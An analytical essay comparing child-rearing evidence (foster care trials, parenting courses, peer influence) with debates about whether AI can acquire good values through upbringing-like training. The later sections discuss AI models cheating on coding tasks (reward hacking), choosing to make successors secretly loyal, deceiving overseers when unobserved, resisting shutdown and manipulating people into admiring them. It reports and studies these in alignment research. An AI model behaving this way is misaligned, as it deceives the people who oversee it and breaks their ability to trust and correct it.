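In early adulthood, the foster-care group's average IQ was still 9 points higher. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a newer analysis in which the foster-care group also coped better with everyday life, and the quality of caregiving partly explained the difference.

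Because children were assigned to families at random, these differences are strong evidence that the placement caused them. They probably understate the harm of staying in an institution, since the researchers analyzed children by their original group, even though all but 13 of the usual-care children had moved to families by age 18. The results on symptoms are less certain than those on IQ because they came largely from caregivers' reports, and a foster parent may describe a child more kindly than an institution's staff would.

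Children who joined a foster family earlier did better in early childhood, particularly on IQ, but by adolescence the advantage was no longer significant. Staying with the first foster family made no clear difference early on, but at 16 the children who had stayed scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on the combined cognitive, physical and brain measures. The trial didn't randomize age at placement or whether a child stayed, so a child's own difficulties may have helped to end some placements. Every child in the foster group joined a family before the age of three, so the trial provides little evidence about later moves.

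### Parenting programmes

Teaching parents to respond differently is a much smaller change than giving a child a new family, and has smaller effects. The Incredible Years is a widely used course in which parents practise praise, play and calm discipline. In 2013, Ankie Menting and colleagues combined 50 studies of the course and found that it reduced children's disruptive behaviour by 0.27 standard deviations on average.

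The measured effect of a parenting course can depend heavily on the measure used. *The “Fostering Changes” Parent Training Programme for Foster Carers* lists earlier results for one course. On a scale of problem behaviours, the effects were 0.95 in a study of 77 people and 1.40 in a study of 36. On a standard questionnaire about the child's mental health, they were 0.30 in the first study and between 0.06 and 0.29 in the second. The questionnaire is probably the better guide, because carers who have just finished a course are likely to notice improvement in the problems it taught them to handle.

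Some programmes have no measurable benefit. *Infant mental health services for birth and foster families* reports a trial with 488 young children entering foster care in England and Scotland. A specialist team worked with some of the families and advised the courts on where the children should live, while ordinary social workers did this for the rest. Two and a half years later, the children's mental health did not differ significantly between the groups. This suggests that expert advice is a weak way to change family life. It doesn't show that family life is unimportant, because both groups received a service.

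### How children pick up norms

When most parents talk about bringing up a child well, they mean getting the child to take on certain norms, not raising IQ or reducing symptoms. Psychologists call this process socialisation. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers tried to explain it with the principles of reward and punishment they had worked out in animals. Ho and colleagues recount that this theory lost supporters and that the field turned to observation, instruction and the explanations children give for their own behaviour.

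The psychologist Martin Hoffman compared three ways a parent can respond to a misdeed: using power, such as hitting the child or taking away a toy; withdrawing affection; or explaining how the act hurt someone else. In a 1967 study with Herbert Saltzstein, children whose parents often explained tended to show more guilt and concern for others, while those whose parents relied on power tended to show less. Hoffman argued that an explanation directs the child's attention to the victim, whereas a threat directs it to the parent. This evidence is correlational, and parents may find it easier to reason with a child who is already considerate.

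Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued in 1994 that no method of discipline is best in every case. A child has to understand what the parent means and then accept it, and either step can fail. A shouted "no" may be clear but seem unfair, while a long explanation may be fair but too hard for a two-year-old to follow. Their account fits the evidence that people treat praise and punishment as messages, and it adds that a child can understand a message and still reject it.

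Children also infer norms that nobody has tried to teach them. In a 2011 study by Marco Schmidt, Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello, three-year-olds watched an adult do something new with an unfamiliar object. The adult never said that this was the right way to use it. When a puppet then used the object differently, children often objected, as though it had broken a rule. They did so mainly when the adult had acted as if the action were familiar, not when she had seemed to improvise. In a 2016 follow-up, Schmidt and other colleagues found that children would enforce a norm after seeing a single action, even when the adult gave no sign that it was a rule.

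It is not obvious how the delta rule could produce this, since neither the child nor the adult received a reward, and the child applied the conclusion to someone else. The child seems instead to have inferred a rule from one example, helped by a strong prior that adults' actions show how things are done. That prior saves children a great deal of trial and error, but it also leads them to infer some rules that don't exist.

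### Parents and peers

Judith Rich Harris, an independent writer on psychology, argued in 1995 and in her 1998 book *The Nurture Assumption* that parents have little lasting influence on personality. She wrote that children learn how to behave at home from their parents, but how to behave elsewhere from other children. Her best example was that the children of immigrants usually end up with the same accent as their classmates, even if their parents never lose a foreign one. She also cited twin and adoption studies, in which the environment that siblings share accounts for little of the variation in personality.

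The accent example is convincing, but only for accents. The twin evidence supports her theory less well, because a small effect of shared environment counts against any influence siblings have in common, including growing up among the same neighbourhood children. Peers can explain the remaining differences between siblings only if siblings have different peers and those differences affect how they turn out. In 2000 Eric Turkheimer and Mary Waldron reviewed studies that had measured differences in siblings' experiences, including their experiences with peers, and found that these explained only a small part of the differences in outcome.

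W. Andrew Collins and colleagues also replied to Harris in 2000. They pointed out that parents choose the neighbourhood and often the school, so they influence which peers a child meets. The same strictness can also make one child careful and another rebellious, and twin formulas then assign its effect to genes or to the remainder, depending on why the children reacted differently. And in trials where parents changed their behaviour, their children's behaviour changed as a result, which couldn't happen if parents had no influence.

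Some experimental evidence also suggests that peers have an effect. Thomas Dishion and colleagues reported in 1999 that teenagers at risk of delinquency smoked more and behaved worse at school after researchers assigned them to a programme that brought such teenagers together in groups. Later reviews disagreed about how often this happens. Harris was probably right that researchers had credited parents with the effects of genes, but her claim about peers has much less support than her criticism of the older studies. The Bucharest results don't refute her, since she accepted that severe neglect does harm.

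### Changing what a model reads about AI

Much of the pretraining text about AI describes machines that lie, seize power or refuse to be switched off. The persona selection model proposes that post-training selects a character from those a language model learned from its training text. If so, a model told that it is an AI assistant might behave like the AIs described in that text. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, called this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

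Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested it by pretraining four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens each. The first trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed documents about AI or about hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, which made up about 9% of the text, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The other two trained on the ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added, such as news articles and science fiction. One model's invented documents showed AIs doing the wrong thing when faced with a serious choice, while the other's showed them doing the right thing and explained why they had rejected the alternative.

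The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Some scenarios were drawn from articles and others from textbooks. The invented documents covered only those drawn from articles, with about 2,800 documents per scenario.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
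|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The last row has the strongest result. The drop from 40% to 6% on the textbook scenarios shows that the model learned more than the answers to particular situations. But one AI system wrote all the questions, so the good answers may have had a recognisable style.

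The evidence that stories about bad AIs cause harm is weaker. Guessing between two options gives a score of about 50%, so a change from 45% to 51% could mean that the model's choices were already nearly random and became more so. The bad stories made no difference on the textbook scenarios. Filtering lowered the scores, but the filtered model had also learned less about the subjects of the scenarios.

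Post-training reduced the differences but did not remove them. Every model was trained on the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest after post-training, the model that had earlier trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had trained on ordinary text.

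The model trained on text about misbehaving AIs also ended up misbehaving less than the ordinary one, the opposite of what would happen if bad examples simply made models behave worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with many examples of a bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. Kenneth Li and colleagues had similarly found in 2025 that mixing text from the abusive forum 4chan into a small model's pretraining made toxicity easier to remove afterwards.

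Surprisingly, the earliest text doesn't seem to have a more lasting effect on a model than later text. When good documents were added only at the very end of pretraining, in an extra billion tokens, half of them about AI, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%. When roughly ten times as many were spread over the whole of pretraining, it was 13.2%. Bad documents could leave a model worse even after post-training if they came late, but not if they were spread throughout. Recent training often outweighs older training, as in catastrophic forgetting, and the "early" environment that matters may be the text just before post-training.

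Training on the good documents lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. It also didn't protect a model from emergent misalignment when the model was later trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior. And choosing between two described actions is very different from behaving well during a week of real work, which models of this size can't do.

Filtering pretraining text may work better for limiting a model's knowledge than for shaping its character. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from pretraining. Their models still lacked knowledge of the subject after further training on 300 million tokens about it, although they could use such information when it was in their input. A model can't easily reconstruct technical facts missing from its training text, but it can learn about lying and ambition from ordinary novels.

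### Running a childhood twice

Researchers can pretrain a model, change a small part of the text and pretrain it again from scratch, which they can't do with a child. Identical twins are the nearest natural equivalent because they start with the same genes, but researchers can't choose what differs between their lives. The Bucharest team did choose what differed, assigning children by lot, but it had to change their food, company, language exposure and affection all at once, so the trial can't show which of these raised IQ. Tice and colleagues can be much more confident that the documents caused the difference in their models.

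Another weakness of the model experiment is that it had only one model of each kind. With 68 children in each group, the Bucharest team could estimate how much of a difference was likely to be chance. The model researchers varied the wording of the questions and the order of the answers, but this is like interviewing one child eight times. It shows how consistent one model's answers are, but not how much another model trained the same way would differ. Adding documents also changed the order of the rest of the text, so the added documents were not the only difference between the models.

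The comparison also helps to explain heritability. All four models had the same design, so design's share of the differences between them would be zero in a twin-style calculation. Yet none of them could have learned anything without it. Similarly, genes can be important to a trait with low heritability, and families can be important to how children turn out even when shared environment explains little of the difference between them.

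Repeating the model experiment mainly takes money. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor that developers use for training, so ten runs of all four versions would take about 800,000 hours. They would show whether the odd result for the misbehaving AIs was due to chance in a single run.

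## The argument that an AI can be brought up like a child

Many people have proposed giving an AI good values by raising it as a good family raises a child. The argument has three premises. The first is that a good upbringing makes a child more likely to become a decent adult. The second is that upbringing works through example, explanation, praise and punishment, which a machine could also receive. The third is that whatever the child contributes to this process is either simple enough for engineers to build or available elsewhere, such as in text. Trials of foster care and parenting courses modestly support the first premise, and critics mostly attack the third.

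### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that researchers could write a simple program to imitate a child's mind and then educate it, instead of writing a more complex one to imitate an adult's. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook: "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He hoped there was so little mechanism that something like a child's brain would be easy to program. He expected educating the program to take about as much work as educating a human child.

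Turing expected that finding a good child machine would take more than one attempt. An experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and try another design. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. AI laboratories do something similar when they build on the designs that scored best.

In Turing's scheme, a punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat whatever came just before it, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. But he thought rewards and punishments could be only part of an education, because each one carries so little information. A yes-or-no signal can at best halve a list of options, so it takes ten signals to pick one word from a list of 1,024, and 2,500 to pick out a 250-word poem. Turing remarked that a child who learned a poem this way, with a blow for every "no", would end up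 very sore. The machine would therefore also need "unemotional" channels through which a teacher could tell it things.

Developers now train language models in roughly the way Turing proposed, with text in pretraining and rewards in reinforcement learning. But Turing was writing about how to make a machine intelligent rather than kind, and a machine could learn everything its teachers know without caring about them.

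### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, criticized the idea of giving an AI a kindly upbringing in his 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The title comes from a television story he had heard about, in which a spaceship captain removes the lever that lets an alien ship pass through asteroids and it works just as well on his own ship. A real lever would do nothing there without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thinks a loving home likewise depends on responses that natural selection built into human children over millions of years, and that a machine without the same machinery would not respond.

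Children's inborn capacity to respond to their upbringing is easy to overlook because nearly every child has it. Parents can see that homes differ, but they rarely see a child who lacks this capacity.

Yudkowsky adds that responding to an environment takes more machinery than behaving the same way everywhere. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs everything a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to sense the cold and trigger the coat's growth. By the same reasoning, programming an AI to become kind if its parents are kind would be harder than programming it to be kind whatever happens. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would still have that goal after being raised by loving parents.

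Children do more than copy what surrounds them. Those who grow up hearing a mixture of broken languages turn it into a creole, a full language with a grammar that the mixture lacked. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Soviet posters and schooling failed to produce selfless workers. An AI whose machinery differs from a child's might not develop a good character from a good upbringing.

The claim about extra machinery does not always hold. One reader of the essay pointed out that a system that multiplies every pair of numbers except 6 and 13 is probably more complex than one that multiplies every pair. A general ability to learn from other people might likewise be simpler than a fixed list of kind acts.

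A bigger problem is that Yudkowsky imagined programmers writing each response "line by line", and nobody writes a language model's responses that way. Training adjusts billions of weights to fit text in which people return kindness, take offence and sulk, and the model picks up these conditional responses whether or not anyone wanted them. Yudkowsky is still right on the basic point that the effect of an environment depends on what is in the learner, so anyone who proposes a good home for an AI has to explain what in the AI would respond to it.

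### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner gave a more hopeful account of how people acquire values in 2022. According to their shard theory, people inherit fairly simple reward circuits and learn their values from experience. AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, describes the theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

*Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* retells shard theory's example of a baby who enjoys juice. The reward strengthens whatever led to the juice, which at first is grabbing the pouch and later includes moving around to find it and picturing where it might be. Together these habits form a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the AI research centre CHAI, gives a social example. When a friend smiles, a person's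 reward circuits respond and strengthen the thoughts that came before, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such occasions, the person comes to value friendship. If several shards are active at once, they compete to determine the person's next action.

In this theory, reward shapes what people want without itself being what they want. For example, a woman who has come to love her family would refuse a drug that gave her the same pleasure that they do if taking it would kill them.

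Pope and Turner's main reason for thinking that people learn their values is that genes have no direct access to what a brain has learned. A person's concept of death forms during life, probably in different neurons in different people, so genes can't contain instructions to connect those neurons to a fear circuit. Engineers have similar difficulty finding the concept of a tree in a trained network. If genes can't attach feelings directly to learned concepts, they must work through signals they can specify, such as pain or a sweet taste.

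Every human life would then be an example of simple rewards turning into complex values, and researchers could study how that happens. Pope draws a comparison with the Wright brothers, who did not have to evolve a bird to build an aeroplane. In Yudkowsky's terms, the machinery behind the lever might be small enough to copy.

However, shard theory's account of learning is incomplete. *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* finds that the account resembles conditioning but doesn't deal with top-down influences on what people value. For example, someone who reads how a factory makes her favourite sausages may stop wanting them even though she has never had a bad one.

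### Miller's objection and the replies

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in October 2022 that shard theory treats people too much like blank slates. Genetic differences account for part of the variation in political views, religiousness and moral intuitions, while the shared family environment often accounts for little. The genetic share tends to grow with age. For intelligence, one review Miller cites puts it at about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. He argued that if genes only set up crude rewards before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates.

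Pope replied that he already expected genes to explain about half of the variation in values, and that the theory was about how genes have this effect. Reward circuits can differ between people, and they keep operating throughout life. He added that an artificial reinforcement learner acts at random at first, and that its reward influences its behaviour more as training continues.

The delta rule can produce the pattern Miller describes. Suppose each child starts with an opinion of singing, V₀, that comes from home, and has an inborn level of enjoyment, r. With a learning rate of 0.2, the child's estimate after singing n times is

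V = (1 − 0.8ⁿ)r + 0.8ⁿV₀

If r and V₀ vary equally among children and independently of each other, the genetic share of the variance is

(1 − 0.8ⁿ)² ÷ [(1 − 0.8ⁿ)² + (0.8ⁿ)²]

The heritability comes to 6% after one occasion, 48% after three and 99% after ten, even though the children learned their opinions from experience the whole time. Real figures would be lower because chance and later influences also matter, but heritability can rise even when values are learned.

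Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on theories of the brain, gave a similar reply. He imagined a girl whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing. If she had a sheltered childhood, she might not come across those ideas until adulthood. Byrnes also thinks it is obvious that people don't have a separate gene for each of the thousands of things they like, such as a brand of chocolate or a particular river.

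Miller's other argument is harder to answer. He agrees that much of the information in an adult brain comes from the environment, but says that genes can depend on the environment to supply it. Lungs need oxygen in the air to grow properly, but it would be odd to say that they learn their structure from the air. Some human motives might develop this way too, through complex machinery that evolved to depend on certain experiences. In that case engineers would have much more to copy than a few simple rewards. Heritability can't show whether such machinery exists, because it measures differences between people and the machinery could be the same in everyone.

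### Approval as an innate reward

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex, acquires its knowledge over a lifetime. The steering part, which includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is largely innate and supplies the rewards. It rewards eating when hungry, penalizes pain, and has dozens of other such rules. Byrnes agrees with shard theory that people learn most of their desires, but he wouldn't call the reward circuits crude. He guesses that describing them would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes.

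In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes (2025) proposes that one of these rewards, which he calls Approval Reward, explains much of human morality and social life. Suppose a boy and Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other. His brain produces a positive reward if she seems pleased and a negative one if she seems displeased. He comes to want Zoe to like him and to like what he does. The reward then spreads to situations where he only imagines what she would think, so he can feel proud of picking up litter on an empty street. Byrnes thinks this reward probably occurs thousands of times a day in most people.

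If a robot's owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices the robot following a rule, Byrnes expects the robot to want her to notice it following rules. It would have no reason to follow them when she is away, and would have a reason to deceive her. The boy's reward, by contrast, depends on his own thoughts, including the thought of what Zoe would say if she knew, so it doesn't disappear when she can't see him.

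Byrnes uses the same idea to explain patience. Someone who saves for three months to buy a car seems to be giving up pleasure now for a reward later. He thinks the saver also gets a reward straight away, from pride in the plan and from telling friends about it.

Byrnes's proposal is a hypothesis that he is still revising. He suspects that a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus are central to the circuit. In June 2026 he added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an older post of his, saying that very little of it was still worth reading. A commenter on *Social drives 2*, his longer account of approval, objected that approval can keep people enforcing a norm but can't explain why they started. One reply was that social patterns begin for other reasons and approval later sustains them.

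Other researchers disagree about how much of this people inherit. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, rejects the view that people inherit mechanisms specialised for social rules, and offers an account based on cultural evolution. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and helped people pass on norms. Byrnes's proposal may be compatible with both, since a general liking for approval is not specialised for social rules.

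### What AI systems have in its place

Byrnes thinks the answer depends on how developers build the AI. Language models learn largely by imitating people, and people have Approval Reward, so the models act to some extent as though they had it too. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake or fragile and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes says he doesn't know who is right ("Beats me"). The question matters less to him than to most, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to general human-level AI.

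Byrnes is much more confident about AIs built as reinforcement learners. They would have no Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it into the reward, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Nearly all published designs reward outward events and ignore what the system is thinking. Even an exact copy of the human reward might have different results in an AI that doesn't grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people. Byrnes is making the same argument as Yudkowsky, but he suggests specifically what the missing machinery might be.

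In his later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers which human drives are worth copying in an AI. He would leave out the ones that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights. He would include Sympathy Reward, which makes a person feel good when a friend feels good, but he thinks it would be dangerous on its own. A powerful AI that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval Reward would restrain such an AI by making it care whether people agree to what it does. Both drives would also have to apply to the right beings, because an AI that felt nothing for people would be dangerous, and one that worried about the feelings of teddy bears would waste resources on them.

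### A rock in a loving family

Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that the training of a sufficiently capable AI matters more than its transistors, network design or learning algorithm. He asks readers to imagine an AI with a loving mother, playmates and a place in society. He expects most AI safety researchers to predict that such an AI would have an alien mind, and he thinks they are wrong.

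Viteri's reason is that only a small range of minds work well. Separately trained image classifiers, for example, often develop similar detectors for curves. He suspects that values converge too, since they are built out of concepts. He even expects that octopuses would have developed fairly human values by the time they invented today's language models, because making computer chips requires planet-wide cooperation.

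Agents can cooperate well without being kind. Viteri admits that a civilisation of paperclip makers could be very well coordinated, and he leaves this problem for later work. He also expects AI to become smart before it becomes wise, so he doesn't think researchers can wait for good values to appear. He thinks they should act like good parents by finding out which ways of raising people make them kind and adapting those methods to language models.

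Byrnes objected that Viteri had assumed a great deal about the AI's nature without noticing. A rock placed in a loving family would sit there. An AI that wandered around the house until it found a chessboard, then played against itself for ten years, wouldn't have a human childhood either. Children play with other children because they want to, and that desire comes from their brains. An AI's childhood would resemble a human one only if programmers gave it a similar desire, and they would then be supplying part of its nature.

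Viteri replied that the programmers would only need to arrange how the model takes in observations, updates its weights to predict them and chooses actions. They would not write down any values. He expected such a model to act in ways that made its surroundings more predictable.

In Byrnes's counterexample, 99.9% of the lines in a training text begin with AB, followed by ten random characters, and the other 0.1% begin with AC, followed by a row of Cs. Choosing C after an A would make the rest of the line easy to predict, but a model trained on this text will give B a probability of 99.9%, because B usually comes next. For the same reason, a model trained to predict a family's conversations would learn when other people say "I'm hungry". It would learn to ignore any hunger signal of its own, since that signal doesn't help predict what other people say.

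Byrnes's objection seems right for an AI that starts from random weights, because prediction alone doesn't give it a child's wishes. It is weaker for a model that has already trained on a vast amount of human writing, a case Viteri also had in mind. He noted that GPT-4 has many human concepts although it has never had a body.

### Human characters learned from text

One reply to Yudkowsky and Byrnes is that a language model doesn't need social drives of its own. If post-training selects a character from those the model learned in pretraining, as the persona selection model proposes, developers can choose one who already responds well to kindness and correction.

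Text might even supply what Byrnes thinks a reward button can't. A novel can describe a woman who finds a purse on an empty street and returns it because she couldn't bear to think of herself as a thief. To predict many such passages well, a model has to connect characters' private thoughts with what they do when nobody is looking. Such passages come closer to Approval Reward than a record of people's public behaviour would.

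But text also describes people who keep the purse, so the result depends on which character the training selects and how firmly. The experiments with invented stories about AIs and with insecure code suggest that a model can learn social responses from text and that later training can change which of them it shows.

A model that portrays someone who cares about approval may behave just like someone who cares, at least in ordinary situations. The two are more likely to differ in situations that no writer has described, or when training rewards the model for acting out of character.

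### What reinforcement learning could do to the character

Reinforcement learning could gradually remove the character a model learned from text, because the text only determines the model's starting point. An innate reward would continue to influence all later learning.

Suppose a pretrained model would cheat on 1% of its coding tasks, and cheating scores 1 point higher than an honest attempt. By the earlier formula, ideal preference training multiplies the odds of cheating by e^β. Suppose a second model's reward includes something like Approval Reward, which lowers the score of a cheating answer by 0.8, so the advantage of cheating falls to 0.2.

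| Strength of training (β) | Cheating, good character only | Cheating, good character and approval term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 60% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 7% |

Both models start with the same good character, but it protects the first model only while training is weak. If cheating lost more reward through the approval term than it gained elsewhere, further training would make cheating rarer.

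Developers can stop training early, fix the tests that allow cheating, or mix in human ratings. Ratings are a kind of approval, but they work more like the owner's button because they depend on what the raters notice. Training on ratings can also teach a model to flatter.

Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment gives some evidence for each side. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks began to misbehave in other ways, which fits the worry that reinforcement learning can override a decent character. But most of this other misbehaviour disappeared when the training prompt allowed cheating, although the reward was the same, so what the model had learned from text about cheating and permission must have affected how the training changed it.

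### Caregivers and power

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, thinks AI researchers should learn from the people who look after children. She points out in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* that people have always had to create intelligent beings who share their values but can also change or reject them. Each generation faces new circumstances, so children who only copied their parents' goals would be badly prepared. Good caregivers pass on what they know and give children a safe place to experiment. Gopnik contrasts this care with a contract, in which both sides trade. A father extends his own interests to include those of his helpless baby rather than bargaining with it.

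Gopnik discusses what an upbringing should aim for, which the arguments about machinery leave out. She thinks that if truly autonomous AI ever exists, people will have to help it create its own goals as well as follow human ones. But she doesn't explain what in the AI would respond to care. Letting a child form its own goals is also less dangerous, because teenagers who reject their parents' values are still surrounded by people at least as powerful as they are.

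Byrnes debates this in his notes through a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that people often behave well because they might get caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. An AI certain it couldn't be caught would lose that restraint, and one that wanted admiration could brainwash people into admiring it. The optimist replies that some people try to live up to what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and they can't manipulate either one. Byrnes says he has gone back and forth on how serious the problem is.

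Parents and pet owners show that people can care deeply about beings much weaker than themselves. But they grew up among equals and still live among them, so their example can't show whether a mind that had never needed anyone's cooperation would stay kind.

### Results that would count for each side

*Shard Theory: An Overview* presents shard theory as a research programme with predictions about people and artificial reinforcement learners. Researchers could test the rival accounts on both.

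To find out what the innate part has to supply, researchers could raise two artificial agents from random weights in the same simulated community. One would get rewards only for its tasks. The other would also get a reward based on what it expected other members of the community to think of it. If the first agent kept the community's rules when nobody could observe it, that would support Viteri. If only the second did, that would strongly support Byrnes. If neither did, the innate machinery is probably more complicated than Byrnes thinks, as Yudkowsky and Miller would expect, although the simulation might also be too simple to teach the rules.

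Researchers could test whether text can substitute for social drives by removing passages about pride, shame and approval from a model's pretraining text. They would then give this model and an ordinary one the same gentle corrections in post-training. If the first model responded much less well, that would be good evidence that models normally get from text what they need to respond to upbringing.

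The next step would be to train both models for a long time on tasks scored only by results, and check at intervals how they behave when there are signs that nobody is watching. If the ordinary model stayed honest even when cheating would have raised its score, the case for upbringing would be much stronger. If it cheated more as training went on, as in the table, critics could fairly say that a good start isn't enough. Repeating the test on more capable models would show whether honesty depends on a real chance of getting caught.

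Evidence from people could also help test these theories. Byrnes's theory would gain support if neuroscientists found the circuit he proposes and showed that children in whom it responds weakly learn fewer norms than other children from similar homes. Shard theory would be hard to defend if people with the same simple rewards and similar experience differed in particular values, such as loyalty to a group, because of their genes.
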